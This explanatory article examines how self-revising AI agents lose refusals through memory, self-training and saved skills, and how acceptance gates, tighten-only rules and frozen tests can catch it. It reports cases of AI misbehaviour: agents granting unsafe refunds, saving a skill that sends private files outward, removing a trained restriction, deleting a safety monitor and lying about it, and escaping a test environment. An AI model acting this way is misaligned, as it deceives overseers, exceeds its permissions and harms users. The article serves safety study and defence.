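The last row comes from an experiment close to the shop's situation. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they earned. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models often copied whatever had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 71.8 per cent measures how models react to a misleading memory, not how often one arises in use.

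The researchers also ran a simulation in which the memory grew by itself. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulation with few test queries, but it suggests that one case can cause such a change, so a weekly check could miss it.

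Retraining had a more gradual effect. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. The model's safety fell steadily over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions before its self-training and carried them out afterwards. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 per cent to 55.3 per cent.

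The workflow that lost most of its refusals looked harmless. An automatic search had optimised it for solving programming problems. It generated three answers and chose among them, favouring detailed ones. When the request is for malware, a detailed answer is a working program, while a cautious one might only print a message.

Agents often failed to spot danger when working with tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused in only 7.28 per cent of cases. Agents also wrote insecure tools or reused sound ones carelessly, which led to unsafe results in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases across eight models.

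None of the fixes tested restored the original level of safety. For memory, telling the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently won back 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which refusals had fallen. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero raised the share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the starting level. A direct warning worked best with malicious projects, where it raised the best model's refusals to 69.0 per cent, but almost a third still got through.

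### What later work found

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience from harmless tasks only, on websites and in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful ones. All seven models complied with harmful requests more often on all three safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 17 to 23 per cent on one web test and from 30.1 to 39.0 per cent in the household. A longer prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains, so for five of the models the researchers also replaced the memories of the harmless tasks with extra system instructions of the same length. Compliance then rose by at most three points, and in some cases it fell.

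Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories were ordinary instructions for tasks, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, and said nothing about when to stop. Each one was harmless on its own, but retrieving more of them made the agent less safe. A filter that looks for harmful content in the shop's memory would therefore flag nothing.

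An unsafe habit can also carry over from one task to another through a saved skill. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends the files again. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on 25 series of tasks, in which an attacker wrote nine of every 21 tasks. All combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a fresh session of harmless requests. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but made malicious tasks more successful in 17, so an operator who looks only at usefulness would probably turn learning on.

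*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a broader risk assessment, adopts the memory and tool tests from the misevolution study. It files the tool tests under uncontrolled AI research and development, which is closer to what developers' policies cover. None of the experiments described here tested the strongest models of autumn 2026. Those models may lose fewer refusals, but they would need to be tested to find out.

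### The tighten-only rule

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes a rule called "monotone tightening". The system may make its own policy stricter without asking, but may loosen it only if a person approves. The paper applies this rule in software called Antaḥkaraṇa, where every action goes through a checkpoint that allows it, notifies someone or blocks it.

The system can propose changes only to policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a list of blocked categories. The proposal format cannot express changes to the tests or the checkpoint. The software compares the old and new policies to determine whether a change tightens or loosens them, regardless of what the proposer claims. It then replays known attacks and past cases under the new policy, and closes any proposal whose actual effect differs from the predicted one. A tightening that passes can take effect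 immediately.

The comparison can be written out precisely. Let $P(x)$ be the set of actions that the policy lets the agent take in situation $x$ without asking anyone. A new policy $P'$ is a tightening if

$$P'(x) \subseteq P(x) \quad \text{for every situation } x,$$

and strictly so if the set shrinks in at least one situation. Any other change to $P$ gives the agent at least one new freedom and has to wait for a person.

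In the paper's one demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 after some near misses, so that less risky actions also triggered a notification. The paper states that its results come from its own test suite. They are evidence that the mechanism can run as one part of a seven-gate sequence, but not that it keeps a busy agent safe for months.

Shao and colleagues' deployment checklist recommends a stricter rule, under which humans review every attempt to modify fundamental goals or safety constraints. That would include attempts to tighten them. The tighten-only rule saves reviewers' time and lets a system react overnight, for instance by lowering the refund limit during a wave of fraud. If the shop doesn't need this, locking the limit entirely is simpler.

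### Whether the rule stops drift

The rule works for the shop's payment ceiling. The agent can lower the ceiling but can't raise it, however many customers complain. But the ceiling has to apply to the whole order, so that splitting the payment doesn't bypass it.

But the rule would not have prevented the fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. SE-Agent stored advice on fixing software without editing a policy, so a program comparing the old and new policies would have found no difference. Similarly, the shop could lock the sentence about refunds in the instruction file and still find that the agent follows it less often as its memory fills with records of satisfied customers. So for refusal behaviour, the shop has to apply the rule to the agent's actions as well as its settings.

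One way to detect a loosening of refusals is to keep a frozen set of requests that the agent should refuse and run both the old and new versions on all of them. If the new version grants any request that the old one refused, the change counts as a loosening, even if the agent only meant to tidy its notes. The set has to be fairly large. If a revision makes the agent grant a share $q$ of the requests it should refuse, a random sample of $n$ such requests will include at least one that it grants with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For a share of 2 per cent, 40 requests give a 55 per cent chance of detection, and 150 give 95 per cent. Repeated checks are also needed because small loosenings can add up over many accepted revisions.

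The shop can also limit what a memory can do. In their safety survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from "activation authority", which is permission for a stored item to influence a later decision. The agent may remember that a customer received a refund in March, but that note should never count as approval for another one. The payment tool can enforce this by accepting approvals only from the staff's own system. Shao and colleagues tried instructing the model to treat memories as references, but this only partly worked, and such an instruction leaves the decision to the model.

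Mao and colleagues tested a repair that resembles the tighten-only rule. Their method, SafeEvolve, has one model look for unsafe passages in each new skill and another remove or narrow them, without adding any text. It also ranks risky skills lower when the system retrieves skills for a later task. Harm in the fresh session fell from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. The prompts in the misevolution study did much less well, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. SafeEvolve reduces harm but doesn't block every risky skill, because the original still enters the library if no valid repair lowers the risk.

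A shop that copied this approach would need to be careful about what counts as narrowing. Removing text from a skill usually reduces what the agent might do, but removing the refund limit from an instruction file expands it. A gate that automatically approved all deletions would also approve those that remove refusals.

### Whether refusals pile up

A rule that lets changes through in only one direction turns random errors into a trend. Suppose the shop's agent proposes moving the $200 refund limit up or down by $2 at random every night, because its evidence is mostly noise. If every change took effect, the limit would probably still be within about $20 of where it started after a month. If only the reductions take effect and nobody gets round to the increases, the limit will be near $170 by then and will keep falling.

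Experiments with memory support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also gave agents experience from harmful tasks, in some cases including refusals. Storing refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. SafeEvolve had a similar problem because it removed some steps that later tasks needed.

Refusing more often doesn't always make a system safer. Customers with valid claims lose money when the agent turns them away. If it passes every doubtful case to staff, they may start approving cases without reading them. Even the lower notification threshold in the Antaḥkaraṇa demonstration could have this effect, since the same people have to read more notifications. A competitor could also exploit the rule by filing enough fake claims to teach the agent to refuse real ones.

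The remedy is to test for lost service as well as lost refusals. A variant of SafeEvolve accepts a repair only after replaying some harmless tasks and checking that the skill still works. In the fresh session, it cut harm by 16.0 points, compared with 17.3 for the basic version, and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unrepaired agent's. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* has a similar check for false alarms. On three sets of recorded cases, adjusting the thresholds cut missed detections from between 50 and 67 per cent to zero without causing any false alarms. These perfect results suggest that the cases were easy to tell apart, so a shop should not expect the same from real refund requests.

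For the shop, a tightening could take effect automatically only if the agent still pays nearly all the valid claims in a frozen set. The agent should be compared with the version that staff last approved, not with the previous night's version. Staff also need a regular date to review the agent's proposed increases, because requiring human approval would otherwise amount to refusing every increase.

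### Changes that are stricter in one case and looser in another

Many useful revisions tighten some permissions and loosen others. Suppose the refund limit is now 200 dollars for everyone, and the agent proposes raising it to 250 dollars for damaged goods and lowering it to 100 dollars for customers who have changed their minds. This isn't a tightening under the definition above, because it gives the agent a new freedom in one situation. The lower limit doesn't offset the higher one, so the whole proposal has to wait for approval.

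Waiting is a problem if the stricter half of the proposal is urgent. For numerical limits, the shop can split the proposal and, while it waits, permit only what both policies allow, $P(x) \cap P'(x)$.

| Reason for refund | Current limit | Proposed limit | Limit until staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 200 dollars | 250 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Change of mind | 200 dollars | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |

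The split version is a new, untested policy, so it needs to go through the acceptance gate separately. It may also be worse than either of the others. The agent might have proposed the two changes together because customers accept a lower limit for changes of mind more readily if the shop is generous about damage.

Instructions in ordinary language are harder to compare. "Use your judgment with loyal customers" could make the agent stricter or looser, depending on the customer and the model. Tests can reveal a loosening, but they can't rule one out because they cover only some of the possible conversations. The cautious default is to treat any rewording of a refusal rule as a loosening. This sends more changes to staff, but refusal rules should make up a small part of the file, and the agent can keep revising the rest.

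"Stricter" can also be ambiguous. A rule that blocks the account of anyone who asks for three refunds gives the agent a new power over customers, even though it sounds strict. The definition handles this case correctly because it depends on what the agent may do, not on how harshly the shop treats people. But it fails when doing nothing is the dangerous choice. If a medical agent stopped passing emergencies to a doctor, its set of permitted actions would shrink, so the change would count as a tightening. Duties to act therefore need to be locked separately from limits on action.

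### Protected settings and developers' norms

Coding agents raise the same problem in practice, because they edit files and some of those files control the agent. Anthropic's limits on what a project settings file can switch on in Claude Code amount to a partial tighten-only rule, because they block the changes that would most reduce human review but still allow some other loosening. The protection depends on where a setting is stored, so an operator who moves permission settings into an ordinary project file could lose that protection.

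An agent may also loosen a restriction while doing what someone asked. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test, published in September 2026, in which an agent asked to fix an application also removed a restriction trained into the application's model. An operator's permission to repair a system should therefore not include permission to replace or retrain its model. If a repair seems to need either, the agent should have to stop and ask.

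A developer can also train a model not to alter its own training, values or instructions without approval. OpenAI evidently regards such changes as a fault, since it published the self-written instruction in the task summary among examples of "unexpected or concerning behaviour". Training a model this way is useful where technical restrictions do not apply, such as in the wording of a summary. But the resulting norm is part of the model's refusal behaviour, and the experiments with memory and retraining give no reason to think that it would survive self-revision better than other refusals. An operator who relies on it should cover it in the frozen tests, using requests that encourage the agent to widen its own permissions or drop one of its rules.

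*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a system could keep its refusals intact with no human input, and reports that safety eroded along every path of self-modification that researchers had examined, mostly in text and code. Repair is harder to establish than damage. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attempt proves a weakness, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. They found little research that checks this after the agent has resumed learning. An operator who restores a lost refusal should therefore repeat the refusal tests after each of the next few revisions, as well as running them on the day of the repair.

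## When to accept a single revision

An agent that revises itself often starts from a conversation that went badly, writes a rule to prevent a repeat, and tries again. A successful retry tests the rule on only one case, but the rule will apply to every later case, including the kinds the agent already handles correctly. For example, after one false claim, the shop's agent might learn to ask for a photograph of the damaged goods, and then start asking for photographs from customers whose parcels never arrived.

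The evidence on what an acceptance gate should require comes from research papers on self-editing agents and from statistical theory, not from developers' policies on AI that speeds up AI research.

### Repairs that damage something else

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, counted how often a successful repair does damage elsewhere. They ran four models on office-style app tasks (AppWorld), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and simulated customer service (τ²-bench). In each of the 16 pairs of runs, one agent wrote lasting rules for itself and the other did not.

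Software around the agent scores its work after every turn. If the scores stall or drop, and a closer look at the latest step confirms a fault, the software saves the session as a test case and posts a notice. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule, which applies provisionally until the gate accepts or rejects it. The agent cannot edit the scoring, the gate or the saved cases.

The gate then replays up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions where some aspects of the agent's work scored well. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule passes if it raises its target score by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

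The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which 1,244 passed. Replays decided 383 of the rejections, and 211 of those rejected rules (55 per cent) had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged protected behaviour. A gate that checked only for improvement on that failure would have kept all 211. Another 420 rules passed on replay, so about a third of the replayed rules that helped with their target failure did detectable damage.

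The real share could be higher, because the gate checks only two protected cases. If a rule damages a tenth of what the agent used to do well, two randomly chosen cases have only a 19 per cent chance of revealing the damage. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 29 cases. The gate also doesn't select cases that resemble the situation the rule addresses, where damage seems most likely.

But some of the 211 may be false alarms. The gate compares each replay with the score saved when the session first ran, not with a new run without the rule. An agent's score varies from run to run, so an unusually low score will tend to rise on a second attempt and an unusually high one to fall, whatever the rule does. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay gives the same verdict. The shop could avoid this problem by replaying every case both with and without the new rule,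 which would double the number of replays.

The software could not replay the command-line tasks because it would have had to rebuild the whole environment each time. For these tasks, the gate checked only whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions and did not look for damage. It rejected no rules in the four runs.

The self-revising agents scored higher in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The agents cost 1.72 times as much to run and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every rule immediately, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the gate.

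### Approved rules that do harm together

One of the 16 self-revising agents got worse as its rules accumulated. On the app tasks, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna led its unrevised counterpart by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run and trailed it by 0.016 in the last. Its active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and each had passed the gate individually. The rules may have competed with the task for the model's attention or given conflicting advice. The data are consistent with both explanations. The decline isn't inevitable, since the agent using GPT-5.6 Terra kept its lead on the same tasks while its rules grew from 10 to 47.

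The system had a second check for this problem, which replayed all the saved cases under the complete set of rules. It missed the decline because it covered only sessions with a confirmed fault and flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas this decline was small and spread over many tasks. Replaying an old session also might not reproduce the decline if a crowded context caused it. An operator could limit the number of active rules and occasionally compare the agent with and without its accumulated rules on ordinary work.

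### Useless revisions that pass by luck

A revision can also pass without improving anything. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 100 revisions that look harmless and are useless, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994,$$

or about 99.4 per cent. On average, five will pass. A 5 per cent error rate may be tolerable for a single decision, but a self-revising agent makes such decisions every night.

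Many systems keep any revision that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule with small language models that rewrote their own prompts, using the same 40 test problems in every round. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run. A check on 120 new problems classed 72 to 100 per cent of these revisions as useless or harmful. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

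ZayxShawn's alternative runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores problems that both solve or both fail. It then works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. If only the new version solves a problem, the stake grows by half, and if only the old one does, the stake halves. The gate accepts the revision once the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins are enough if there are no losses, and a single loss raises the total needed to ten.

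In a test with one large improvement hidden among useless proposals, this gate accepted only the improvement. With a smaller improvement, it gained 14 points, compared with 18 for the simple rule, so the stricter gate misses some real progress. *SAGE* (2026) also combines item-by-item comparison with a hypothesis test, for agents that edit their own skills.

The 5 per cent limit in ZayxShawn's gate applies to each revision, not to the whole run, so 100 useless proposals could produce up to five bad acceptances on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a gate with a single error budget for the entire run, and each revision may use a shrinking share of it. This bounds the total risk however many revisions the agent proposes, but later revisions have to meet a much higher standard. If each revision uses half of what remains of a 5 per cent budget, the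 tenth has to pass at a level of about 0.005 per cent. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) simulated a budget that shrinks over time. A revision that really raised success by 27.5 points had an 85 per cent chance of acceptance in the first round and a 4 per cent chance in the 64th.

### The Two-Gate rule

In October 2025, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proposed a rule that stays valid over any number of revisions without a shrinking budget. It combines a required margin of improvement on held-out data with a cap on complexity:

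$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)$$

$$H_{\text{new}}\subseteq G,\qquad \mathrm{VC}(G)\le K(m)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $h_{\text{old}}$, $h_{\text{new}}$ | The trained predictor before and after the revision |
| $\hat R_V(h)$ | The error rate of $h$ on the validation set $V$, which played no part in training |
| $\varepsilon_V$ | The most by which an error rate on $V$ should differ from the true one, for any predictor in $G$ |
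| $\tau$ | The smallest true improvement that justifies a revision |
| $H_{\text{new}}$ | All the predictors that the revised system could learn |
| $G$ | A family of predictors, fixed in advance, that the system may never leave |
| $\mathrm{VC}(G)$ | The VC dimension of $G$, a measure of complexity: the largest number of cases that $G$ can label in every possible way |
| $K(m)$ | The cap on complexity, which may depend on the number of training cases $m$ |

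The margin includes $2\varepsilon_V$ because both measurements can be wrong. The old version's measured error may be too high by $\varepsilon_V$ and the new one's too low by the same amount. If the measured improvement is still at least $\tau$ after subtracting $2\varepsilon_V$, the true improvement is at least $\tau$.

The cap makes $\varepsilon_V$ meaningful, because a system that can grow without limit will eventually be flexible enough to fit the validation cases by accident. With the cap, one value of $\varepsilon_V$ covers every predictor the system could reach, so the operator may reuse the same validation set, provided that nobody used it to choose $G$, the cap or the margin.

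Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every accepted revision lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. This limits the number of accepted revisions. If $\tau$ is one percentage point, for example, a system that starts with a 30 per cent error rate can have at most 30. They also prove that the final version is close to the best that its design allows, if each version has the lowest training error available to it.

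The proof assumes that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the validation data are independent of the training data. The shop's cases don't come from one fixed distribution, because customers' requests change with the season, and if word spreads that the agent accepts claims without a photograph, more people will make such claims. A language model that rewrites an instruction file also doesn't search for the lowest possible training error. The gate must stay fixed too, which is another reason to lock the evaluator.

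The complexity cap is the hardest condition to meet usefully. Suppose the shop freezes the model, makes its answers deterministic and limits the instruction file to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible files is then finite, so a cap exists. But under a standard bound for finite families, the shop would need about 58 million test cases to be 95 per cent sure that no file's score was off by more than one percentage point. That figure is very pessimistic, because real files are nothing like random strings of tokens, but nobody has proved a much smaller one for such an agent. If the agent can also add code and memories, there may not even be a finite cap.

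The shop can still model its acceptance gate on the rule, without claiming that the theorem applies, by requiring a gain larger than the usual variation between runs and limiting how much the agent may write. It would also need its frozen refusal tests, because the overall error rate can fall while a rare and costly kind of error becomes more common.

### Small losses against a moving standard

Suppose the shop's agent correctly refuses 99 per cent of the requests it should refuse, and the gate lets each revision lose up to 0.5 percentage points compared with its parent. After 40 revisions, the rate of correct refusals can be as low as

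$$99-40\times 0.5=79 \text{ per cent}.$$

Allowing a small drop in score is reasonable. On 500 test requests, chance alone typically moves a score of 99 per cent by about 0.4 points, so a gate that tolerated no drop would reject many harmless revisions.

If the gate instead compares every candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the version that staff last approved, and allows a total loss of 0.5 points, the minimum acceptable score stays at 98.5 per cent whether there are 40 revisions or 400. A fixed baseline also makes drift easier to detect. A single loss of 0.5 points is hard to distinguish from noise, but ten such losses put the agent five points below the baseline, a difference that is clear in a test of 500 requests.

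This comparison takes 50% more test runs, because a gate that already runs the candidate and its parent now has to run a third version. Once the agent has used up its allowance, the gate will also block even a very useful revision if it loses another tenth of a point. The baseline goes out of date, as test cases do, so someone has to approve a new one from time to time. If staff do this every month and accept a loss of 0.5 points each time, the system can still drift by up to six points a year, so they also need to compare it with the original version occasionally.

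A fixed baseline doesn't prevent the agent from adapting to test cases that it meets again and again. Fresh cases do, and Wei and colleagues give a formula for how many a gate needs. Let $\Delta$ be the true change in the error rate, $\hat\Delta$ the change measured on $n$ fresh cases, $N$ the total number of comparisons the gate will ever make, and $\delta$ the accepted risk that any of them misleads. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparison satisfies

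$$\Delta\le\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The gate accepts a revision only if the right-hand side is negative. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, accepting measured improvements of just over five points takes about 2,400 cases for a single comparison, or about 6,100 for each of 100 comparisons. Making more comparisons adds relatively little to the number of cases each one needs. The main expense is finding 6,100 new cases every time, or 610,000 altogether, and having somebody decide the right answer for each. The formula covers the worst case, so a shop could often manage with fewer, but it probably couldn't afford a new set every night.

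A compromise is to screen revisions on reused cases and save fresh cases for the revisions that pass. If each of 100 useless revisions has a 5 per cent chance of passing each stage, only about five will reach the fresh cases, and the probability that at least one passes both stages is about 22 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for a single stage. However, a real improvement with an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage has only a 64 per cent chance of passing both.

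### Safeguards that disappear without changing a test result

Even comparing a revision with the original version on fresh cases can miss a lost safeguard if another safeguard still prevents the harm. Suppose the shop's instruction file and its payment tool both limit refunds to 200 dollars. If the agent deletes the limit from the file, the tool still blocks larger refunds, so every payment test gives the same result as before. But if someone later raises the tool's limit, perhaps so that staff can issue larger refunds, nothing will hold the agent to 200 dollars.

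So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked" and the gradual loss of overlapping safeguards "masked erosion". In their main experiment, an agent works with notes that sometimes contain another user's login details. Four written safeguards tell it whose details each note holds, to check them against the user's own, to verify the account after logging in, and never to act for anyone else. The researchers measured how often the agent misused credentials under all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They call a combination protected if the rate of harm is at most 5 per cent. For a set of safeguards $T$ with harm rate $h(T)$, they define the margin as the smallest number of deletions that ends protection:

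$$\text{margin}(T)=\min\{|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\ h(T')>0.05\}.$$

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full set had a margin of 2. Masked deletions, which left the agent protected, caused new harm in 1.6 per cent of trap tasks, compared with 42.2 per cent for other deletions. A typical test batch had 40 tasks, about four of them traps, so it would reveal the harm from a masked deletion only about 6 per cent of the time.

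The researchers ran 411 revision loops under ten gate rules. In most loops, a program proposed deleting one safeguard in each of eight rounds. The table shows five of the gates in the credentials experiment, with six loops per gate.

| Gate | What it requires | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin (2 at the start) | Misuse after a switch to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | More solved tasks than the parent | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
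| Harm veto | The same, and no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large audit | The same as greedy, and little harm and none of it new in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | The same as greedy, and protection that survives the loss of any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | A statistically significant gain on shared tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

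The large audit kept the agent safe under the original model but let it lose most of its redundant safeguards. This did harm when the researchers gave the revised instructions to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The safeguards had been interchangeable for the original model, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the label showing whose login details a note contained. Stronger models showed little of this effect, so the danger arises mainly when operators move an agent to a cheaper model without testing it again.

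The paired test did best because deleting a safeguard brought almost no benefit in this experiment, so there was rarely a significant gain to find. It still accepted 2 of 42 masked deletions. Assuming that the chance of accepting each deletion stays the same, So and colleagues project that the chance of losing protection under this gate rises from 0.3 per cent after eight rounds to 19 per cent after 64 and 77 per cent after 200.

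The paired test protects much less if a safeguard slows the agent down. In a simulated clean-up job with a limit of three steps, the agent completed 30 per cent of harmless tasks with all its safeguards and 100 per cent with none. Deleting the safeguards was a real improvement by the gate's measure, and 7 of 12 loops lost protection under the paired test.

More test data can make a gate more likely to accept a revision that removes a safeguard, because a larger batch lets the gate detect smaller gains. When a safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20-task batches kept it and all six with 40-task batches lost it. An operator who enlarges the test set to reduce the number of revisions accepted by chance should therefore protect safeguards in some other way.

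One option is to make the safety text read-only. In four loops, a language model rewrote the instructions freely, but the software restored the original safety text before testing each candidate. The final versions solved 72.5 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the starting version. They caused no harm with the original model and misused credentials in 1.9 per cent of runs with the weaker one. In the clean-up job, freezing only the rule to ask the owner before deleting anything kept all six loops protected and lowered the success rate by about five percentage points compared with the greedy gate.

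Behaviour can still change when some of the text is frozen. One of the four final versions had gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. In three runs with GEPA, an existing tool that optimises prompts, all three final versions kept every credential rule word for word, but in two of them the template for notes had become an instruction to log in with the stored details. With the weaker model, those two versions misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

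The margin-aware gate doesn't depend on a safeguard's wording staying the same, but the operator has to know what the safeguards are and do 30 extra runs for each one. In the clean-up job, the gate protected every loop by keeping three safeguards, but this lowered success by 35 points. It also let the agent weaken the wording of a safeguard in all three loops with free rewriting.

These experiments show how gates respond to repeated proposals to delete, not how often deployed agents would make them. Strong models in the experiments also avoided some harms without any written safeguard. For the shop, the easiest precaution is to lock the refund limit in both places and, before changing the model or the payment tool, to test the agent on simulated payments with each limit switched off in turn.

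## Which safety questions to answer first

Testing the shop's agent with one refund limit switched off is informative only if the agent can't alter the payment tool or the record of the test. Most safety questions about a self-revision feature depend on one another in this way, which suggests an order for the enabling gate. A question comes first if the answers to the others rely on it:

1. What can the system write to, and does that include its evaluator, its records or the gate?
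2. Would people notice a revision?
3. Can they undo it?
4. Do the safeguards survive many revisions?
5. What new abilities might result?
6. Is the gain worth the remaining risk?

This order is a reconstruction from research on self-editing agents, not any developer's policy. Large developers' policies concern frontier models (the most capable ones) and AI that speeds up AI research. They tend to start with how capable a model is or, more recently, whether people can monitor it.

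### How the answers depend on one another

Suppose one in ten of the agent's nightly rewrites is bad, and a monitor that reads the log catches nine in ten of the bad ones and never raises a false alarm. After a night without an alert, the chance that the rewrite was bad is about 1 per cent. If half of the bad rewrites also stop the log from recording them, that chance rises to nearly 6 per cent. If all of them do, it is 10 per cent, the same as with no monitor.

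The log can't show which of these cases applies, so before relying on monitoring, the shop has to find out what the agent can write to. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

The developer should first ask whether it can undo a bad revision. This requires an archive that the agent can't alter, and someone has to notice that the revision was bad and work out when it took effect. The second question is whether safeguards survive many revisions. Testing this means letting the agent make many revisions, which the developer shouldn't do until it can detect and reverse a failure. The danger of new abilities comes third because it depends partly on whether the agent still refuses to misuse them. The benefit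 of revision comes last because the developer can't weigh it against the remaining risk until it knows what that risk is.

Safeguards come before abilities here because the shop can say in advance which refusals should survive, but it can't list every ability that might appear. This is the weakest part of the argument. A new ability can defeat a safeguard, for example if the agent learns to write a script that splits refunds, so the opposite order is also defensible. In practice, the same trial would answer both questions.

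### What counts as an answer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that means "no-go" |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | A list of everything that later runs load, and failed attempts to change each locked component with the agent's own credentials | The agent can change its evaluator, its records or the gate, or nobody knows whether it can |
| Noticing | Staff or monitors find planted revisions, without warning, within a time limit set beforehand | They find them too late to prevent harm, or only when the agent reports them |
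| Undoing | A rehearsal that restores an earlier version and removes whatever grew out of the bad one | Traces of the bad revision still affect later runs, or the agent can do irreversible harm before anyone checks |
| Lasting safeguards | A trial of many revisions, followed by the frozen refusal tests | Refusals fall below the fixed baseline by more than the allowance |
| New abilities | Tests of the revised system with all its new tools and skills | It can do something serious that the existing safeguards don't cover |
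| Gain | A comparison with the same system with the feature off, including the cost of the checks | The gain is too small to distinguish from chance, or a narrower feature would bring most of it |

The time limit for noticing a bad revision should depend on how soon it could do harm. OpenAI has published some detection times, but for models in training and testing, not agents that revise themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have left plenty of time to act, but OpenAI already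 knew about the incident when it ran the replay.

A live incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A rewritten refund rule would probably be harder to spot, because it looks like any other edit.

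IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. To undo a revision, the shop would need a similar record of which memories and skills came from which version of its agent.

In the trial of safeguards, the shop should also let the agent make at least as many revisions as it will make between reviews. The simulated service agent in the misevolution study behaved steadily until round 60 and then collapsed, so it would have passed a 50-round trial. The shop should run the trial several times, because the agent may change differently in each run.

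Researchers have studied the early questions in this order the least. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedure examine gains in ability more directly than whether constraints survive and people can still intervene. An operator will therefore have to produce much of the evidence itself.

On the last question, OpenAI takes a similar position about AI research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes its view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe. Whether to go ahead would then depend on people's ability to keep control and on democratic choices about the benefits and risks. So OpenAI treats control as a condition for going ahead, however large the benefit.

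### Starting with monitoring

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the essay's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

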